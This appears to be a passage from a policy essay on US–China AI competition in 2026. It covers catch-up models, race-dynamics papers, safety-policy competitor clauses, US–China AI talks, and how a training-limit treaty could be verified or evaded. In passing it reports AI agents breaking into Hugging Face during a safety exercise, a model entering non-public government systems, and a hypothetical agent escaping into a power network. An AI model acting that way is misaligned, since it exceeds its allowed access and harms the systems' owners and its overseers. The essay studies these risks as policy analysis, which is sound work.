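After Washington restricted Fable 5 in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that the order could give a big boost to open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This argument is strong only as long as good new open models keep appearing. If Beijing ended Chinese releases, the existing models would gradually fall behind.

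If Chinese open releases stopped, American models might soon take their place. The gap between Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days, so if Chinese releases had stopped in early December and American developers had kept up their pace, an American model would have led the open field within about three months. The US government could then have much more influence over which new abilities became freely available, because a rule against publishing American weights would no longer leave a stronger Chinese model available to download. Start-ups and researchers in many countries would face higher prices or weaker models as a result.

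Closure would do much less to ease the fear that China will overtake America if America slows down. An export rule would not stop Moonshot from training its next model. Western testers could still examine models that Chinese companies sold through an API, but they would have to guess about any that Beijing kept entirely at home. That uncertainty would make it easier for American companies opposed to limits to exaggerate how close China was. Closure might slow Chinese progress somewhat if companies also stopped publishing their methods, since Chinese developers learn a lot from one another's work.

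## Whether Chinese competition defeats a national restriction on training

The most common objection to American limits on AI development is that China would take the lead. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. Chinese developers would then catch up with the American ones and pass them.
3. Being overtaken would be worse than the dangers that the restriction avoids.
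4. A restriction by one country therefore defeats its own purpose.

President Trump relies mostly on the third premise. On September 13, shortly after Amodei proposed a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

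David Sacks has argued for the first two premises more explicitly. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" if America ties itself up in regulation (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That question is hard to reconcile with his warning, because a voluntary slowdown would use up the lead as quickly as a compulsory one.

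Trump treats the Chinese threat as ruling out a slowdown, but Amodei accepts that a limited one is possible. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

### Whether China would keep going

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would keep racing and win if America slowed down "complete BS".

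*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a more careful objection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) It notes that supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would rather both held back than both raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. The paper replies that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, China's pace is partly a response to America's. The payoffs may also differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments feared losing control of AI more than coming second, each would want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so.

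There is little sign of that trust. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep market dominance, and pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Chinese developers also compete with one another, and Beijing has shown little interest in halting their training runs. The first premise is therefore probably right about a slowdown the United States began alone. But Chinese companies are already short of chips, so they could not easily speed up to take advantage of it.

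### How long the lead would last

A simple model shows what the second premise depends on. It is only an illustration. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same pace. The leader then cuts its pace to a fraction s. A share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, so that share slows too, and the follower now advances at (1 − d) + ds. Each month the gap shrinks by

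(1 − d) + ds − s = (1 − d)(1 − s)

and the two sides reach parity after

L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

A follower eight months behind a leader moving at half speed catches up after 16 months if its progress is fully independent (d = 0), and after 32 months if half its progress depends on the leader (d = 0.5). In the spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. Under the later estimates, the follower would catch up much sooner.

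| Lead | Half speed, d = 0 | Half speed, d = 0.5 | Three-quarter speed, d = 0 | Three-quarter speed, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (CAISI, May) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 months (AISI, December, hacking only) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 months (Raschka, December) | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

However sharply the leader slows down, it will have lost L / (1 − d) months compared with full speed by the time China catches up. With a three-month lead, that is three months if d is 0 and six months if d is 0.5. Amodei hoped in September that pacing would add a year or two. Even one extra year would require d to be at least 0.75, so his goal probably exceeds his own limit unless something else slows China. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would require d to be only 0.25 or more with the same lead.

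Amodei does want to slow China by other means. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's November essay supports three bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Even partly effective controls could delay parity considerably. If the leader starts three months ahead and slows to three-quarter speed, with d at 0, China reaches parity in a year. If tighter controls also cut China's pace by a fifth, the gap would shrink by only 0.05 months each month, and parity would take five years. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so Chinese developers will probably still need foreign chips.

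The model leaves out theft, which could suddenly end the American lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) warns that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. Until they can, faster American progress also gives China more to steal. A slower pace would give laboratories time to improve security.

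### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The essay *America First*, written soon after Kimi K3's release, points out a tension between two popular claims, that Chinese companies mainly copy American models and that they would overtake America if it slowed down. If they mainly copy, they can't easily overtake a slower America, and slowing American models might be enough to slow the world. The essay admits that its evidence is thin. Nobody has measured how much of each foreign release derives from public American models, and the essay proposes that someone do so.

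Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of their developers' talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation. Of these, only distillation depends on American progress. Chinese developers also learn from American research and from seeing which products work, but American companies use techniques that Chinese companies developed, too. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains came from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, they suggest that d is fairly low.

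The difference in computing power suggests a higher figure. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast (the square root of 3.5) at equal capability. That alone would widen the American lead, but the lead has shown no steady trend over the past two years. Chinese companies might be making up the difference by borrowing. If so, their own research supplies 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the progress they need to keep up, and d is about 0.47. This inference is loose because unreleased American models may be further ahead than the public ones.

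The value of d would also change during a slowdown. A follower that is nearly level has little left to copy and needs its own discoveries to move ahead. Parity would therefore be less of a disaster than the argument assumes. On Parrack's numbers, an American company that returned to full speed at that point could still have an advantage in research. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, well above the ratio of five to one in Epoch AI's 2025 figures for AI supercomputers. The company's advantage could disappear if China pooled its chips in one project, however, because even at nine to one, a company with a tenth of American compute would have slightly less than that project.

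Pacing may also set developers back less than the formula implies, because working at full speed causes delays too. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

### Whether being overtaken is the worse outcome

The third premise compares two dangers. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raises the chance that China takes the lead by 20 points. The restriction is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead is less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Trump said in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and someone who agrees will reject almost any restriction. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might accept a large risk of a Chinese lead. Much of the disagreement about the third premise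 is therefore about how dangerous AI is, rather than about China.

Amodei fears a Chinese lead for two reasons. Chinese projects might run the same risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, so an American restriction would only change where the catastrophe began. If they avoided those risks, he thinks China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

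Bauschard agrees with Amodei's essay that the United States can't simply stop, but he considers the rest of its argument vague. A country can lead in test scores and trail in robots, factories or the use of AI in hospitals, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply lines as well as AI. He finds a contradiction in the essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools once China has them. Amodei could reply that both outcomes are possible and that a government has to prepare for both.

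The military objection depends on how quickly AI is improving. At an ordinary pace, a three-month lead in programming would hardly decide a war. If AI systems were rapidly building better ones, it might. But hurrying would also be most dangerous then, because that is when a developer is most likely to lose control of its AI.

A large American lead also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

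### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) explains why developers who all fear a disaster might still take too few precautions. In their model, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus q, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its q.

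A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to just under q − Δ, so winning is worth about q − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)q. The second team stays behind as long as the second value is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can choose a safety level of up to

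q = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.25 and e = 1, the leader chooses q = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If e falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. So a larger lead makes the race safer, which supports Amodei's idea of a budget. But a belief that "whoever wins with AI wins" pushes e toward 1 and makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and better knowledge of rivals' capabilities can each increase the danger. Both have increased recently. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company could make models near the frontier. Several Chinese companies now can, and anyone can download their models and test them.

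In the later paper *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety work move faster and save money, but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. OpenAI's abandoned training run resembles this kind of setback. Competition penalizes some carelessness when the careless developer bears the loss, but not when the disaster harms everyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested such a game on people. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and they chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests that an American slowdown could make Chinese developers more careful as they drew level and American developers less careful.

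In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute that goes to research lengthens the transition to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1%. Requiring each laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

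Gan took his assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. His more useful result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. An American law would fall between these cases, because it would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are one another's closest competitors, but not the Chinese companies a few months behind them. It would therefore remove much of the pressure to race, at least until the Chinese companies came close.

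But the United States would lose its lead if it adopted Gan's common rule alone. The rule adds 51 months of delay, while even an eight-month lead with d at 0.5 covers only 16. A smaller cut is more realistic. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute adds only about four months, because the total stock of chips keeps growing.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published what they learned, since nobody could get ahead. Chinese open weights don't have this effect, because they come out after a delay and the leading American companies keep their discoveries private.

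### How cheap open models change American incentives

A closed model earns a premium mainly while it is better than the free alternatives. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and the premium has to cover that cost, the premium must bring in $125 million a month with an eight-month lead, or about $333 million a month with a three-month lead. A shorter lead could push a developer to start the next run sooner, because its current model is losing value, or it could discourage investors from paying for that run.

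Prices have moved as this reasoning predicts. In August 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. It now charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Moonshot's price for output tokens rose from $2.50 for Kimi K2 to $10 for K3.1 Pro, so the two companies' prices are converging. Competition among American companies and more efficient chips probably explain part of Anthropic's cuts. Profit margins are also hard to infer from these prices, because the cost of producing each token has fallen too.

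Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned in July that American frontier models might become expensive niche products. So far, spending on them has not fallen. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026, when Kimi K3 came out, than in the first half of the year. But companies sign computing contracts well in advance, so a loss of customers could take a year or more to affect spending.

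There is some evidence that Chinese competition speeds up releases. When R1 became popular in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He later said that the prospect of the world building on Chinese open models was a factor in OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. But an earlier release does not necessarily mean an earlier training run, because a company can publish a model it has already finished.

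In the fall of 2026, the leading companies showed that they could pause or delay training despite Chinese competition. OpenAI stopped training two months after Kimi K3 came out, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, after Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro. These delays were short enough to fit within a three-month lead, and a much longer delay would be a harder test of whether companies can hold back.

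Chinese competition has had its clearest effect on lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. A company can profit from the Chinese threat and still believe in it, so its interest is a reason to check its claims about the threat, but not to dismiss them.

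The argument has also worked against measures that would barely have affected the US lead over China. In May, Trump pulled the first draft of his order on government previews of new models, saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (WRTV, *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said a light review limited to national security "probably won't slow leading US labs much" (The Star, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, 2026).

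A related complaint is that a slowdown would give China the open-weight market. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, cites three billion downloads of Qwen in six months and argues that the inspections and recall powers Amodei proposes don't suit models that anyone can modify. That is a fair warning to Congress about how to write a testing rule. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, so training those models faster would do little to win this market.

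### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Some companies' safety rules take competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

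Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. If another company passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy further by dropping its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. According to *Time*, the new version provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those conditions, a company in second place could continue a run that it would have to delay if it were first. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

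A Chinese open-weight model could plausibly trigger clauses like those from 2024 and 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests and refused none of them. If an attacker can download it, a strict filter on an equally capable American model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. This reasoning applies only to abilities the open model already has, so it doesn't justify weakening the safeguards on a stronger model. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would strongly influence everyone else's standards. A law that set minimum standards for all American companies would prevent them from using one another as an excuse, though they could still cite Moonshot when lobbying to change the law.

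### Whether dangerous abilities would spread anyway

Another objection is that restricting frontier training is pointless because open-weight models will give everyone the same abilities a few months later. This is largely true of hacking abilities that already exist, because an American limit on future training runs cannot take K3.1 Pro away from a criminal who has downloaded it.

For new abilities, whether Chinese competition defeats the restriction depends on d, the fraction of a frontier delay that carries over to the open models. If the frontier is delayed by D months, the open models are delayed by d × D months. With a three-month lead and d at 0.5, the United States could delay the frontier by six months before the open models caught up, and the open models would arrive three months later than they otherwise would. If d were 0, they would arrive on schedule.

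The slowdown would hurt defenders in either case, because they use the lead to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open one of similar strength. They would have less time for this if American developers slowed down and Chinese developers didn't. A government could compensate by giving defenders each new model sooner, for instance while the developer was still waiting to use it for AI research.

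A model can also cause harm without anyone downloading its weights. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own safety exercise. A restriction that prevents a more powerful model from escaping in this way is useful even if a Chinese developer publishes a similar model several months later, because researchers would have those months to learn how to control such models.

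## A US–China agreement and how it could be verified

If the United States and China limited training together, each could slow down without falling behind the other, and the race objection would be much weaker. Each country would need to know that the other was complying. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit training.

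### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China began official talks on AI before Trump returned to office. According to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. Officials held a first session during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

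After Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

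CCTV compares the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. AI incidents are harder to recognize than missile launches. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An agent that escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company's network would look much like American hacking, so a quick warning could be valuable even without a limit on training.

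The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. In 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the CCTV-linked account that reported DeepSeek's export registration expected officials to discuss common definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected an exchange on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there was nothing to announce and called the talks "a work in progress". On November 24 a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as scheduled for that month. Neither government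 appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for coordination against AI risks and for human control of the technology, but it mentions no agreement on military use. Nothing in these accounts would stop a training run. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again.

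On September 23, the day before the White House talks, Altman and Amodei appeared before the United Nations Security Council and asked for common standards. The Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it can't impose a limit that either opposes. Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN that month and global rules again in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His objection doesn't rule out a deal between the two governments, but Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which makes a joint limit unlikely for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

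### What a treaty to limit training would contain

The most complete public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries could join. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if they declared them and accepted monitoring. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model.

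These limits are strict enough to prohibit companies from training another model with as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a smaller cluster is unlikely to break the main cap on its own.

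If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would match the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP example run after about 26 months. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient or violations harder to detect. This ban is probably its hardest provision to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. It would also criminalize a lot of ordinary computer science.

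Inspectors from a joint technical body would check compliance, and countries could also use their own intelligence services. Penalties would start with measures such as trade sanctions. If a country refused to stop a dangerous project, others could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

A treaty meant only to pace development could use the same institutions with a higher cap, though even a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. A government that wanted only to slow automated research could instead limit the compute each company uses for it, as Lifland and colleagues propose for American companies. Foreign inspectors would then need to know how the chips were being used as well as how many there were.

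### Counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. On its own, a country can study satellite images, electricity use, customs records and financial data, and listen to whistleblowers. It needs the other side's permission to inspect data centers, chip factories and developers. Methods that rely on the chips themselves, such as tracking their location, also require changes to hardware or software.

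Counting would start at the factories. Inspectors would record each advanced chip as it was made, follow it to a registered data center, and later check that it was still there. They would not have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of registered chips are missing, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting it. A training run just above the draft's cap is much harder to catch this way, because it would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days. If a country diverted that many from a registry of 10 million chips, inspectors would need more than 100,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

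Random checks also can't find chips that never entered the registry. If the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 were about as fast as H100s, 1% of them could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three weeks. Factory records can be wrong too. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more than two million of the processors used in its AI chips. A treaty would therefore have to begin with an amnesty or a buyback for undeclared chips, and some would probably stay hidden.

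Location checks could make diversion harder. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne describe a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after t seconds is at most

c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. A chip that stopped answering would give inspectors a reason to visit. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a government with a good laboratory might be able to extract the key and answer from somewhere else.

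### Watching power and construction

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need substations and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates the power of major sites from satellite images of their cooling systems, along with permits and company statements. When it launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the listed sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute. An intelligence agency could cover a much larger share, since Epoch AI is a small organization that uses public information and had concentrated on the United States.

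What such monitoring can detect depends mainly on the size of the run. The table uses the earlier assumptions about chip speed and power.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power for the whole facility |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A new 400-megawatt site would be very difficult to conceal. A government might hide a 40-megawatt cluster inside a large factory that already used a lot of electricity. A 0.4-megawatt cluster uses about as much power as a large supermarket, so nobody would find it from its power use. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed for the same amount of computing will fall.

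The compute caps that are easiest to verify from outside restrict developers the least. Verifying a 10^27 FLOP limit takes little more than satellites, but today's developers can stay at the frontier while training well below it. A 10^24 FLOP limit would restrict almost everyone, and verifying it would take a nearly complete register of chips.

### Checking workloads without exposing secrets

Registered chips would still be used for permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to tell this work apart from a forbidden training run without reading the models' weights or customers' messages, because neither country would let the other see them.

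Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. Inspectors take hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer must show which declared run each one belongs to.
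4. The developer proves that the record is genuine by letting a trusted computer repeat short stretches of the run, to see whether one checkpoint really leads to the next.

If both countries helped build that computer, it could report only whether the results matched. The match would be approximate because large runs on AI chips rarely repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Shavit's method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the chip's own software.

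A newer RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), tries not to depend on any single device. It suggests combining security features in the chips with separate monitoring equipment attached to them, which could, for example, record the traffic between machines. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips, since training usually needs much faster ones than serving customers does. Baker and colleagues conclude that six largely independent layers of checks could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of chips, but they warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheater.

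Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model practicing on tasks spends most of its time generating answers in both cases. Separate sites can generate these answers even if only slow links connect them. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on volunteers' computers around the world.

Pretraining can also be spread across sites, though with more difficulty. Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained on a trillion tokens across three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's declaration threshold but far below its cap. Spreading a run over many small sites would hide it from satellites more easily than from a chip register, because the same number of chips would still be unaccounted for.

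### Inspectors and whistleblowers

People can reveal what instruments miss, such as a new algorithm or an unregistered cluster. An engineer could tell inspectors which building to visit without stealing any documents. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues include interviews and reporting programs in their six layers.

The evidence suggests that insiders rarely speak up. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Grimes (2016) used three exposed American secrets, including the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, to estimate that each participant has about a 4 in a million chance per year of giving a secret away. At that rate, a secret project with 1,000 staff would have only about a 1% chance of exposure in three years. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made secrets seem easier to keep, and no treaty body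 offered those participants asylum and a reward. If such offers raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, the chance of exposure would be 63% in the first year. But China could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and an American company can also make its employees afraid to talk.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with the right preparation, verifying AI treaties might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. However, his examples are large training runs. The preparation also includes installing monitoring features in chips years before anyone signs a treaty, and the number of unmonitored chips will grow the longer governments wait.

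Each method would miss some violations, but a cheater would have to evade all of them at once. Together, they could be good enough to stop a country from secretly building AI at the scale of today's leading companies. They could not rule out someone training a model with a few hundred chips. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a few hundred chips can do, which will increase each year as algorithms improve.

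### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that rivals will not trust one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept permanent domination or the risk of a global disaster. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

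A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the power supply or chips with malware, and finally bomb the data center. If every country expected this response, none would gain by racing for sole control. To make the threat more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centers far from cities. It also recommends tracking chips and protecting model weights from terrorists and criminals.

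Unlike a treaty, the plan has the advantage of not requiring anyone to sign anything, but it depends on each side recognizing a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may miss a breakthrough that comes from better algorithms, or attack because they wrongly believe one has happened. METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress at Anthropic supports his argument, since a foreign spy agency would usually know less than evaluators inside the company.

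*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) argues that the comparison between AI sabotage and nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the retaliation would be devastating, whereas AI progress is gradual and sabotage might only delay it, since a developer can restart from a checkpoint in another data center. Bombing an American data center could also start a nuclear war.

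Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence also had to work with unclear red lines, and that governments can clarify them by talking. This is a fair answer on red lines but a weaker one on detection, because Cold War governments could at least count missile silos.

The draft treaty ultimately relies on deterrence, through the threat of sabotage or force. Deterrence would be much less likely to cause an accidental war if inspectors could show that a suspicious data center was harmless. The incident channel could help with both the treaty and deterrence.

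### Published weights under an agreement

A limit on training would have to deal with models that anyone can train further. An agreement could not undo the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could limit how far people build on it.

The draft's 10^23 FLOP cap on further training addresses this, but it is harder to enforce than the main cap. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep without registering them, would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months. They could retrain many smaller models, but couldn't hold K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory. Retraining the largest models needs bigger clusters, so the authorities would have a better chance of stopping it.

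An agreement would also need a rule for adding up compute. Without one, a developer could publish a model just under the cap, and ten other companies could add more training in turn. Counting all compute from the original run onward would prevent this, but a company that downloaded a model might not know its full history. Distillation raises a similar problem, since the student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher model. A cap on the finished model's abilities would cover both cases, though officials would have to test the model before its release.

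Both governments would have to control new releases. China could use the export license in its October draft. The US government has no general power to stop an American company from publishing weights and would probably need a new statute. A common rule might require developers to test models for hacking and biological risks before publication and delay the release of any model that failed. France and other countries with capable developers would also have to adopt the rule, since otherwise companies could publish from those countries.

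Such a rule is a more realistic first step than a cap on training. Both governments fear criminals who use open models to attack banks and power grids, and neither would have to reveal its unreleased models to the other, since the rule covers only weights that a company is about to publish. It also fits the agenda that Bessent described. Abiri argues in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next address what developers must do before release. Requirements before release matter even more for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't recall weights after publishing them.
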